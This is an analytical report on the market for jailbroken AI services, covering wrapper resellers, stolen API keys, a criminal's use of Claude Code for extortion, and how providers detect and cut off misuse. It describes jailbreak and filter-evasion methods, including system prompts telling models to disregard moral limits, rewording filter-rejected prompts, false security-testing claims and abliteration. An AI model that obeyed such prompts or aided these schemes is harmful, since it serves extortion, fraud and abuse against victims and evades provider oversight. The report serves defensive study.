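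Xanthorox's system prompt also told the model to disregard moral limits. This was strange, because an owner who controlled the model, as Xanthorox's supposedly did, could have trained the restrictions away. When asked, Xanthorox's replies repeatedly identified its underlying model as Google's Gemini Pro. The researchers sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models against its rules. Google's confirmation is stronger evidence than either of the WormGPT identifications, because Google could check its own records. Google has since listed Xanthorox among services that claim to be independent but rely on jailbroken commercial models.

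The developer also banned phishing sites and copies of bank websites, and customers who tried to create them would lose their accounts. Sancho and colleagues think a seller who depends on a large provider has to be careful about what customers do, because obviously criminal requests may attract the provider's attention. They think the product lacked internet access for the same reason. The developer described Xanthorox as a tool for ethical hacking, so the rules may also have been partly legal cover. If the researchers are right, a provider's monitoring makes these products worse even before the provider catches anyone.

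By the end of 2025 this kind of service dominated the market. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found fewer new brands than in earlier years and no sign that criminals had built competitive models of their own. They think the reason is cost, since a reseller can exploit models that legitimate companies have already spent billions on. They also point to KawaiiGPT, a free, downloadable wrapper that sends requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. A reseller with a free rival has to offer more than a jailbreak, such as convenience, reliability or extra tools.

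### Kriminal and its prices

Kriminal, a wrapper service that came to public attention in August 2026, sells all three. It operates on the open web, where Google indexes it, and sells subscriptions at listed prices. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* gives the prices and approximate message allowances of its five tiers, which is enough to estimate the cost per message.

| Tier | Price per month | Messages per month | Price per message |
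|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | None |
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
| Ghost | $99 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

These figures hold only if subscribers use their whole allowance. Kriminal also sells single messages for ten cents, so an Agent subscriber who sends fewer than 130 a month would save money by paying per message. The price per message falls with each tier until Ghost, where it rises. Ghost customers are presumably paying for the extra features.

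According to Todd in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Kriminal's Operative tier adds role-play, live web search and a coding mode, Shadow Dev adds image generation, and Ghost adds four specialised agents. Kriminal charges separately for some jobs, including $0.55 to $0.90 for a dossier compiled from public sources and $0.12 for tracing a cryptocurrency payment.

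ThreatDown describes the four agents as tools for money laundering, exploit development, document analysis and identity fraud. The money laundering label goes further than Kriminal's own description, which mentions following money and tracing assets, as fraud investigators also do. The descriptions of the agents for "offensive code" and "identity construction" are harder to interpret as legitimate, especially given the site's name.

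In an advertisement on a cybercrime network, the operators denied that Kriminal was a jailbreak on top of another company's model. But the code that its website sends to visitors' browsers lists Grok as the main model, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 for specialised work. When ThreatDown got the chatbot to name its model, it answered Grok 4. The code lists versions of Grok 3 instead, but both models come from the same company.

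ThreatDown also says that Kriminal uses Claude to handle long documents. Todd points out that the evidence for this is weaker, because Claude appears only in the code, which doesn't show how Kriminal got access to it. Anthropic would need to find the account, or whoever was supplying the access, to confirm the connection.

Kriminal's home page advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody outside the business has checked these numbers, and a seller has an incentive to inflate them. If they are accurate, each user has sent about eight messages on average. At ten cents each, the messages would have brought in $1,840. Subscriptions could have brought in more, since people often pay for allowances they don't use, but these figures would still be low for a thriving business.

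Kriminal's customers pay to avoid Grok's refusals and to keep their names off the account. ThreatDown presents the $12.99 price as a sign that criminals can now afford the most advanced AI, but access to Grok was never expensive. Someone with the right skills could do without Kriminal, since FAR.AI's automated search found a universal jailbreak for the newer Grok 4.5 for about $58, less than the price of a month of Ghost.

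ThreatDown sells security software, and its article ends with an advertisement for a report that gives readers "six months to prepare". Much of what outsiders know about this market comes from companies that also sell security products. Simonovich's report, for example, recommends several Cato products. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), an academic study of cybercrime forums, mentions security companies' marketing of the threat alongside heavy press coverage. These companies' commercial interest is a reason to distrust how they describe the threat more than their technical findings, which other researchers can often repeat. Findings that make a threat look smaller deserve some extra trust. Sancho and colleagues called Xanthorox "somewhat underwhelming", although they work for Trend Micro, which sells filters for AI systems.

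Kriminal's dependence on suppliers gives its competitors a selling point. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that a service called Luciferus appeared on the Exploit forum on 24 August, offering a model that no provider could patch. The seller claimed the model was proprietary, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that the service uses Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The advertised price was $35 to $75 a month on the forum and $22 to $47.14 on the service's own website. Sophos got the cheapest version to write a program for controlling someone else's computer, but did not run it to see whether it worked.

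### Sellers who deliver nothing

FraudGPT's developer, who used the name CanadianKingpin12, advertised on a dark-web site that the tool could build phishing pages, check stolen card numbers and write malware that security software could not detect. Talos, Cisco's security research group, tried to buy access. After long negotiations, the seller provided a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a "crack" that would get past FraudGPT's own login page. Several other victims told the researchers that the same person had cheated them.

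Lin and colleagues also received nothing when they paid for FraudGPT, WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to send access automatically. They found complaints from buyers who said the same had happened to them with DarkBERT and DarkBARD. In total, there were failed purchases or reports of them for five of the 14 services in the study. This doesn't prove that all five were always fraudulent, since a seller may deliver for a while and then stop.

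Customers who read only the sales listings would have seen no warning, because the complaints were on general discussion pages. Criminals also can't easily complain to a bank or the police, particularly after paying in cryptocurrency.

Some sellers defraud their customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised discounted access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Some of these customers may only have wanted a cheaper subscription, so this case is as much about consumer fraud as about jailbreaking.

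A list of criminal AI services is therefore a poor measure of what criminals can do. Such lists often include FraudGPT and its advertised abilities, although two research teams tried to buy it and neither got a working product. Anyone assessing a new service should look for evidence that an independent buyer got access, asked for something harmful and received a usable answer. That evidence exists for Xanthorox, but for Luciferus there is still no evidence that the answer was usable, because Sophos didn't test the code.

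### Criminals who use the models directly

The most serious cases in these sources did not involve a reseller. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and extort money. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

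Claude Code can run commands as well as write programs, and the criminal used it at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped to break into networks and collected passwords. It then sorted the stolen records, which included medical and financial data. Ordinary ransomware gangs lock their victims' files, but this criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead. Claude analysed the victims' finances, suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

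The criminal had given Claude Code standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. LayerX's researchers later succeeded with a similar claim. Account monitoring is more likely than the model to detect this kind of lie, because someone who targets 17 unrelated organisations and then writes ransom notes is unlikely to be a legitimate tester.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a filter for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. Its report is first-hand because it could examine the sessions, but outsiders cannot see them, and the published examples are simulations of the originals. The report also doesn't say how much victims paid, so the size of the demands does not show how much the criminal earned.

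Even so, with sums this large, subscription prices are irrelevant. One ransom of $75,000 would pay for Kriminal's Ghost tier for 63 years. An extortionist probably prefers direct access because the provider's own agent is more capable and there is no middleman who might steal the data or disappear. Check Point Research found from forum discussions that even criminals who wanted to run their own models usually concluded that commercial ones were more productive.

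The same Anthropic report describes someone in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thinks this person could not have built it without AI. The buyers got a finished program and may never have known that Claude helped write it. Closing every wrapper service would not have affected this business, because the seller sold the model's output rather than access to the model.

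Anthropic's 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, suggests that direct use has become more automated. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated much of the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Several attackers used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have received bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the bounties did not turn this person away from crime and only added a second source of income from the same victims.

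Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found none of this misuse on Claude Fable or Mythos, and it credits the safeguards on those models with greatly reducing their ability to help with cyberattacks. Tests of Fable make that claim plausible. But Fable had been on sale for less than three months by the end of the period and was suspended for more than two weeks of that time. Attackers also had older Claude models that already served them well. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such crimes are.

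### Who the buyers are

Nobody has surveyed the people who buy unrestricted access, and sellers' advertisements show only whom they hope to attract. Forum posts suggest that many potential customers would rather not pay. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* found many requests for free access to services such as WormGPT. Since early 2024, discussion of jailbreaking mainstream models has largely replaced talk of these services. Some people who might once have bought access are apparently trying to jailbreak models themselves.

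People who pay may be less skilled than those who don't, as security companies often assume. That would fit with what they are buying, but the available evidence doesn't confirm it, because a skilled criminal might also pay $35 a month to save time. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* names Telegram as the main place to sell, so studying sales channels there might reveal more about customers than studying the public forums where most researchers look.

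The clearest evidence of what buyers do with their access comes from 2024, when the security company Permiso deliberately exposed a key to an account on Amazon's Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several companies. Someone began using the key within minutes. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* explains that the company recorded every request and answer, and that the traffic came from an application for sexual role-play. Slashdot's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* quotes Permiso's finding that users made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days, almost all of them sexual.

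Ian Ahl, who led Permiso's research, told Krebs on Security (2024) that subscribers pay the host of a chat service, and the host hijacks somebody else's account to avoid paying for the model. He said much of the conversation was harmless role-play, but part of it involved rape and the sexual abuse of children. Permiso linked the traffic to a site called Chub, which denied any involvement. Chub told The Stack that it ran its own models and that the people responsible could have used any of several interfaces.

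People who subscribe to a chatbot service that runs on stolen accounts may not know the accounts are stolen. Many of them want something like the erotica that OpenAI has repeatedly promised adults and failed to deliver, and a lawful service that offered it might win them over. It would not win over those who want sexual material involving children, which no legitimate provider could offer.

Permiso's recording covers one key for two days, so it cannot show what share of all buyers want sexual content. Other sources confirm that sellers see a market for it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models, found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, with advertised uses that included erotic role-play and malware. Kriminal includes role-play in its second paid tier and above. Xanthorox answers as a flirtatious woman. Sancho and colleagues could not see how this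 would help criminals, but thought it might appeal to other customers.

When a provider closes a reseller's account, it may still hold the requests that the reseller's customers sent through that account. Staff could classify a random sample as crime, lawful sexual content, illegal sexual content or something else, and publish the proportions. These would give a better idea of what customers want than an advertisement does, although they would describe requests rather than people. A few heavy users can account for most of the traffic, and a wrapper service may send everyone's messages through one account.

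## Cutting off paid access

Defenders can try to stop a paid service at six points, from the jailbreak it relies on to the person who runs it. If they succeed at any of them, the service has to replace what it lost or close.

| Target | Who can act | What they can see | What they probably can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The model's provider | Requests and answers | Who the reseller's customers are |
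| Account or key | The provider, or the customer whose key a thief has taken | Volume of use and charges | What the reseller earns |
| Intermediary server | Cloud and network companies | Their own customer's account and traffic | Whether the model access is stolen |
| Payment | Card companies, PayPal, cryptocurrency exchanges | Amounts and often names | What buyers ask the model for |
| Website or channel | Web hosts, domain registries, Telegram, Discord | The sales page | Whose account pays for the answers |
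| Operator | Courts and police | Whatever the others hand over | Anything the others have deleted |

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the company monitors Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models to businesses. Classifiers check requests and answers, and other software looks for repeated abuse. Microsoft keeps this material for up to 30 days, but its staff may read only what the system has flagged. If they confirm abuse, they email the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain.

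That procedure suits a customer who has broken the rules. If a thief is using the customer's key, the warning goes to the victim, who may not know what it refers to. Microsoft also lets some approved customers with confidential data turn the monitoring off, and then it stores none of their requests. A thief using one of their keys would presumably leave much less evidence.

### The Storm-2139 case

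Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that used stolen Azure keys to generate prohibited images. According to Microsoft, the case began in July 2024, when Phillip Misner, the head of its AI incident response team, learned that someone was using a customer's key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

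Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices; and users, who made the images. The main tool, de3u, gave users a simple form for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL-E. It ran on the user's computer and sent requests to a reverse proxy, a second program that relayed them to Azure. Together, the two programs attached a stolen key to each request. De3u also showed when Azure's filters had rejected a request. Users reworded those requests, shared what worked and made thousands of harmful images.

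Several companies carried part of this traffic. Requests passed through Cloudflare's network, and finished images went to an Amazon computer in Virginia. Amazon could have found the images, but it could not have known whose key had been used to make them. Microsoft received the requests, but they appeared to come from its own paying customers. Microsoft also owns GitHub, where two of the alleged operators kept code, but the code alone would not show who was running it with stolen keys.

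On 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. The judge allowed the company to seize a website central to the operation, and the case became public on 10 January 2025. Members of the network then speculated online about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, but nobody appears to have verified this.

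On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed an amended complaint naming four people. Microsoft alleged that Arian Yadegarnia of Iran controlled both de3u and stolen keys, and linked Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam to versions of the proxy. It had also identified someone in Illinois, but dropped its claims against that person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Microsoft asked for damages in an amount to be set at trial, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit*.

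The complaint also lists seven unnamed users. It accuses four of making degrading images of celebrities. The other three allegedly used the stolen access but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Better filters would not have stopped those three, because their access depended on having a key.

The stolen keys gave Microsoft a straightforward claim under computer-fraud law. Microsoft also argued that evading its content filters broke the US law against getting round copyright protections, because the filtering software is a copyrighted work. If a court accepted that argument on its own, the law might also apply to people who jailbreak a model from their own accounts, including hobbyists.

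Microsoft referred the case to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol in March 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations that runs to June 2026, says the action cut off the group's income, but gives no figures and mentions no judgment or arrest. In another case on the list, Microsoft seized 240 domains from a phishing business called Fake ONNX in November 2024, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison in February 2026. Prosecutors may still bring charges over Storm-2139, but at least one of the people named appears to live in Iran, where American and European police have little power.

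The members' quarrels helped investigators identify defendants and show that people were frightened. Microsoft describes the quarrels as evidence of a powerful deterrent, but frightened people can return under new names. Microsoft could check for a lasting effect by comparing how many stolen keys it found in use before and after the seizure.

### Who pays for stolen access

The trade in stolen keys now reaches well beyond people who want forbidden images. Unit 42, the research and incident-response group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a market of "transfer stations", which sell cheap access to several companies' models. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Their customers are often software developers who want a discount or live where the provider does not sell its models. Some stations send requests to a weaker model than the one the customer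 paid for.

The owner of a stolen key usually receives the bill. Unit 42 has handled cases in which a transfer station was using an exposed key within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Victims had little chance of recovering the money. A provider that can bill the victim has less financial reason to look for theft than one that must absorb the loss, although it risks losing the customer.

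Matt Lenhard found that resellers also get cheap access by exploiting free trials, other companies' unprotected support chatbots, stolen credit cards and chargebacks, in which a buyer gets a card payment reversed (summarised in Willison, 2026). The proxy software they use is legitimate and open source, so taking it down would hurt honest users and achieve little.

Customers can limit the damage themselves. Unit 42, whose parent company sells products for managing keys, recommends spending limits, alerts for unusual use and keys that expire quickly. A spending limit is sensible despite that commercial interest, because it caps what a thief can resell unless the thief has taken over an administrator's account and can raise the limit.

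Payment companies can sometimes disrupt this trade too. Sysdig, another security company, describes a group that resold stolen access through Telegram and Discord and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. PayPal can freeze a seller's account if someone reports it. No company can freeze a cryptocurrency payment between two private wallets, although an exchange may learn who cashes out the money. Some of these businesses may depend on very few people. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that Pillar Security traced one commercial operation to an individual who used several aliases. Arresting that person might end the business, but the police would first have to identify them.

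### What a ban costs a reseller

A reseller that opens its own accounts loses money if the provider bans each one before it has paid for itself. Kriminal's cheapest paid tier works out at 6.5 cents a message. Suppose a reseller earns that much, pays 1 cent a message for the model, and spends $5 to replace each banned account (the last two figures are invented). Each message then leaves 5.5 cents, so the reseller breaks even after $5 ÷ $0.055, or about 91 messages per account.

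If each account carries 20 messages an hour, the speed of detection has this effect:

| Time until ban | Messages sent | Income minus model costs | Result after replacing the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 1,000 | $55.00 | $50.00 profit |
| 25 hours | 500 | $27.50 | $22.50 profit |
| 10 hours | 200 | $11.00 | $6.00 profit |
| 5 hours | 100 | $5.50 | $0.50 profit |
| 2.5 hours | 50 | $2.75 | $2.25 loss |

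Faster detection hurts resellers much more when detection is already fast. Cutting detection time from 50 hours to 25 makes a reseller use two accounts for every 1,000 messages instead of one, which lowers the profit on those messages from $50 to $45. Cutting it from ten hours to five lowers the profit from $30 to $5. A provider could therefore halve its detection time with almost no effect on resellers, then put them out of business by halving it again later.

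Resellers can respond by raising prices. At 50 messages per account, a reseller would have to charge 11 cents per message to break even. It could also send fewer messages through each account per hour, which might delay detection but would require more accounts at once. If subscribers use only half their allowance, the reseller earns 13 cents per message sent and breaks even after 42 messages per account.

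The provider can also make accounts more expensive to replace, for example by checking identities or payment cards. If a replacement cost $20 instead of $5, the reseller would need to sell 364 messages from each account to break even, and would lose $9 on an account that lasted for 200. Raising the replacement cost may be better than banning accounts faster, since a quick ban relies on less evidence and will catch more honest customers. It is less effective against a thief who uses other people's established accounts.

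Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based business that sold fake Microsoft accounts, shows why replacement cost matters. It created about 750 million of them. It needed so many partly because Microsoft often disabled them within hours, according to a news report republished by Arkose Labs, a security company that helped Microsoft with the case. Fast detection did not ruin the business, presumably because its software could create new accounts for almost nothing. Microsoft says fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it seized the group's infrastructure.

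Seizures also work better when the defender repeats them. In 2023 Microsoft took legal action against people who ran pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a network security testing program that ransomware gangs also use. It followed the first seizures with more than 238,000 notices to hosting companies. Microsoft reports that the average number of servers controlling these copies fell by 68%, and that their average lifespan fell from 49 days to 18. The number began to rise again in March 2025, with a sharp increase in China. Since years of repeated action greatly reduced the number of servers but didn't eliminate them, seizing a single website is unlikely to end a trade in model access.

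### Where blocked buyers and sellers go

A ban can work as the provider intended and still fail to prevent harm, because the reseller connects its service to another model or the buyer finds another supplier. This displacement is the main objection to spending money on any of these measures.

Some resellers switch models quickly. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* reports that the developer of one proxy program added support for it the next day. Another proxy already held 55 DeepSeek keys. But WolfGPT and two similar services stopped working when OpenAI retired the models they used, although other models were available.

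People who are cut off may find it easiest to switch to a commercial model with weaker safeguards, such as Grok 4.5, which was far cheaper to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Strong safeguards therefore protect a provider's own model, but some of the people it turns away will go to a competitor unless the other leading providers improve their safeguards too.

Open-weight models are harder to deal with, because a downloaded copy has no account to close. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, using the links between models and their training data. The researchers tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. But the total overstates the choice available, since 8,647 were compressed versions that take less memory to run, mostly made from other uncensored models.

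In the same study, 32 of the 16,106 forum listings searched were relevant. Twenty of the 32 promoted finished applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for services like WormGPT. This small proportion doesn't show how many criminals use such models. The search used the names of known models, so it would have missed sellers who hid what they were using, and people who run a model at home don't need to advertise it.

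Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its parameters directly instead of retraining it. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered this way in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. Free software now automates the editing and can finish in minutes. NPR also describes a case that looks like displacement in progress. Someone on a cybercrime forum asked how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended one of these programs instead.

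Running a large model still takes expensive hardware, but some criminals avoid that cost by using models that other people have left unprotected online. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* summarises research by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, which found hackers exploiting thousands of open-weight models. The OECD entry, which is partly AI-generated, describes no particular crime, so it is better evidence that criminals have the opportunity than of how much harm they do.

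### Cost, quality and delay

Blocking a buyer is useful when the substitute costs more, works less well or takes time to arrange. How far this is true depends on what the buyer wants. If every buyer could switch at once to something just as good, blocking would only keep the provider's name out of reports of the misuse.

Many uncensored models can replace a commercial one for sexual role-play. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 3,446 whose developers advertised them for that purpose, compared with 413 for offensive hacking. Someone who wants a lawful erotic story will probably find a suitable model, and little harm results if they do. A modest model can also write scam emails, so a provider that refuses to write them may do little to reduce fraud.

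The erotic role-play service Muah.AI runs on uncensored open-weight models, but its more expensive memberships, at up to $99.99 a month, add stronger models such as GPT-4o. This suggests that some customers will pay for quality, and that a free model without refusals is not always good enough, even for role-play. However, these memberships also include voice calls, which may be what some customers are paying for.

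Model quality matters more in hacking, where a weak model may miss the flaw or write code that doesn't run. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to NPR. That delay helps organisations only if they use it to fix their security flaws, and it doesn't stop an attacker who already has a jailbreak for a leading model.

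A year is also a short time. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion had a model from 2025 or earlier. If the estimate is right, open-weight models may now be able to support a similar operation, and blocking that person today would achieve less than it would have then. However, the estimate describes the best open-weight models, and the laptop of about $400 that NPR cites for running an altered model at home could run only a small one. Someone who wants the largest models has to buy or rent much better hardware, and a company that rents it out can also see a payment and close an account.

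The available measurements show more about how often uncensored models answer harmful requests than about how capable they are. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that abliterated models answered 68% of its harmful test requests, compared with about 13% for the models they came from. This doesn't show whether the answers would have helped a competent criminal. A better test would give the same realistic tasks, in a closed test network, to a leading model with its safeguards off and to the best uncensored model that runs on ordinary hardware. The gap in completed tasks would show how much capability a blocked buyer loses by switching. Testers would need to repeat the comparison every few months, because both kinds of model keep improving.

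Displacement also deprives defenders of information. While criminals use a commercial model, the provider can read their requests, warn victims and give evidence to the police, as Microsoft did with Storm-2139. Once the criminals move to a private copy, the developer can no longer see what they are doing. In a serious case, a provider may therefore have reason to watch an account briefly before closing it, to find out who is behind it and whom they are targeting. That is hard to justify if the model is giving real help with an attack in the meantime, but the provider could block the dangerous answers while it investigates.

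## Judging motive in a real case and choosing the defence

Whether a provider should watch a suspicious account or close it at once depends partly on who is using it, and staff seldom know. They have the requests, the answers and some account records, and they may have to decide within hours. A sensible procedure starts with the decision that can't wait:

1. Rate the harm the requested output could do, and block it if the rating is high.
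2. Gather evidence of conduct, such as repeated attempts, scale, resale and links to other accounts.
3. Estimate how likely each motive is, allowing for how common it is among people who jailbreak.
4. Choose a response that suits the likeliest motives and does tolerable damage if the estimate is wrong.
5. Check for errors afterwards, and reopen the case if the conduct changes.

### Rating the harm

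Staff can rate a jailbreak's harm without knowing anything about the person behind it. The Frontier Model Forum's draft method for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores much the same four things as Anthropic's severity scale and gives each up to three points, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Added capability matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the result. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises companies not to rely on the draft before then.

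That method rates the jailbreak, but someone reviewing an account also has to rate the answers it received, because a person can use a powerful jailbreak to get a rude poem. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) scored models' answers on how readily someone could act on them and how much they added to what was already easy to find. Most answers were refusals or general information no more dangerous than a basic internet search. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards.

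A reviewer can ask the same two questions about a real conversation. If the answer was both usable and hard to find elsewhere, the provider should block the method, whoever found it, and look for other accounts that have used it. A low score is less conclusive, because someone may test a jailbreak on a harmless question before using it for a dangerous one.

### Why the wording reveals so little

Someone who pastes in a jailbreak from a forum has shown no skill. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment with 92 participants that even people who write their own jailbreaks need not be experts.

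The subject of a request can mislead too. Europol's cybercrime report, *IOCTA 2026* (2026), warns that AI tools blur the line between legitimate and malicious use. The requests at the centre of the Claude Fable 5 dispute were an example. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that Anthropic could not remove the ability they relied on without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) looked for measurable differences between jailbreak attempts and ordinary messages, such as length or complexity, that a provider might use to tell them apart. Their paper, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, covers 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections. Most of the conversations came from general users of chatbots. Two smaller collections came from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference,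 and another from a site where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations.

The researchers used software to score how toxic each side of a conversation was. They counted a jailbreak as successful if both the user's and the model's messages were toxic, and as failed if only the user's were. They counted 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. They then sampled 103,981 conversations, spread as evenly as possible across the collections and types, and calculated 12 measures for the users' messages, including length, variety of vocabulary, reading level, how far a compression program could shrink the text, and how predictable the text was to a small language model.

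The researchers compared the groups using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random message from one group scores higher than a random message from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, while 1 or −1 means that the groups don't overlap. The researchers treated values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible, and 33 of their 36 comparisons fell in that range. The largest difference was in word count. Users' messages averaged 86 words in successful jailbreaks and 46 in normal conversations, but the delta was only 0.20. This means that a random message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation only about 60% of the time, ignoring ties.

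Specialists did not stand out from the general public either. The two DEF CON events drew on the same community, yet their collections differed more than any others. In the one collection that covered a long enough period to show change, from April 2023 to May 2024, users' messages became neither more toxic nor more complex, while the models' replies became less toxic after an update. Creo and colleagues conclude that human jailbreakers have reached a practical limit, and that talk of an endless arms race is mistaken.

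Their definition of a jailbreak is a serious weakness. It would class a polite request for a nerve gas recipe as a normal conversation and a user who swore at a chatbot that swore back as a successful jailbreaker. Some of the similarity between the groups may therefore come from mislabelled conversations. The data also predate the strongest filters and the automated searches that found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, so the ceiling may no longer hold.

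The researchers ignored users' intent because they thought it too hard to measure in such data, so their results can't show whether a hobbyist and a fraudster write differently. But the results give a reviewer good reason not to assume that a professional wrote a long or elaborate prompt.

### Evidence from conduct

A person's behaviour before and after a jailbreak is more informative, although each sign has innocent explanations. Hobbyists, novelists and criminals all try again after a refusal. Once they succeed, a hobbyist will probably stop or pick another target, while someone who needs the output will probably go on to the next stage of the task. A very high volume of messages suggests software, but academic researchers automate their tests too.

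A reseller's account may carry unrelated conversations in several languages at all hours, with the same instructions added to each. The account of a company that has built a legitimate app on the provider's model may look the same, but the company can explain its business when asked. Shared payment cards or identical texts can link accounts to one operator. A shared internet address is weaker evidence because a whole university may use it.

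OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes cases in which the company's investigators combined signs like these. In one, a few accounts drafted emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting for Nimbus Hub, a firm supposedly in Hong Kong. The users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which are normal on the mainland, while Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. They were mostly active during mainland office hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They also asked where US federal offices were, and one wanted help installing software that swaps faces in live video.

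A recruiter could have made almost any of these requests, and the model answered many of them from public sources without a jailbreak. The requests looked suspicious in combination. The emails also followed a pattern that Western governments had warned about, in which foreign intelligence services flatter officials, offer easy money and quickly move the conversation to a video call. OpenAI banned the accounts but claimed only a "possible intention" to recruit the officials. It could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

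The evidence was much stronger against a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia. The group revealed its purpose by using ChatGPT for office work. It translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and wrote daily reports giving each victim a "kill" value, the amount it hoped to take in a final payment. In isolated cases, scam workers asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Translation and bookkeeping are harmless in themselves, so a filter that judged each request separately could easily have let them through.

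Some cases depend on evidence that the provider can't find in the account's own record. OpenAI began investigating one Russian account after a lead from Meta. The account's articles on African politics could have been ordinary commentary, but investigators found its text on Facebook pages posing as local news outlets. Other articles had appeared on African news sites under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist.

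OpenAI chose these cases for publication, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. The report also omits how many accounts its investigators looked into and cleared, so readers cannot calculate how often this kind of inference is wrong.

### From signs to likelihoods

A sign that nearly all criminals show can still be poor evidence of crime if criminals are rare. In an invented example, 10,000 accounts have tried to jailbreak a model, and 100 of them belong to criminals. An automatic detector catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

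| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not criminal | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged accounts, about 15%, belong to criminals. A provider that banned every flagged account would also ban 495 people who aren't criminals, including hobbyists, novelists and security researchers, and would still miss ten criminals.

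The detector helps staff decide which accounts to examine first. If each examination takes half an hour, staff who check only flagged accounts will spend about three and a quarter hours for each criminal they find. If they picked accounts at random, they would need 50 hours.

If an examination turns up further evidence, the probability is easiest to update using odds. The odds that an account is criminal start at 1 to 99. The flag is 18 times as common among criminals as among others (90% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 99. Suppose staff then find that the account has asked about the finances of several unrelated companies, and that such questions are ten times as common among criminals as among others. The odds become 180 to 99, a probability of about 65%.

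That calculation holds only if the two signs are independent among both criminals and non-criminals, and often they won't be. A researcher who automates tests will probably send many messages and use several accounts, so counting these as independent signs would exaggerate the case against them.

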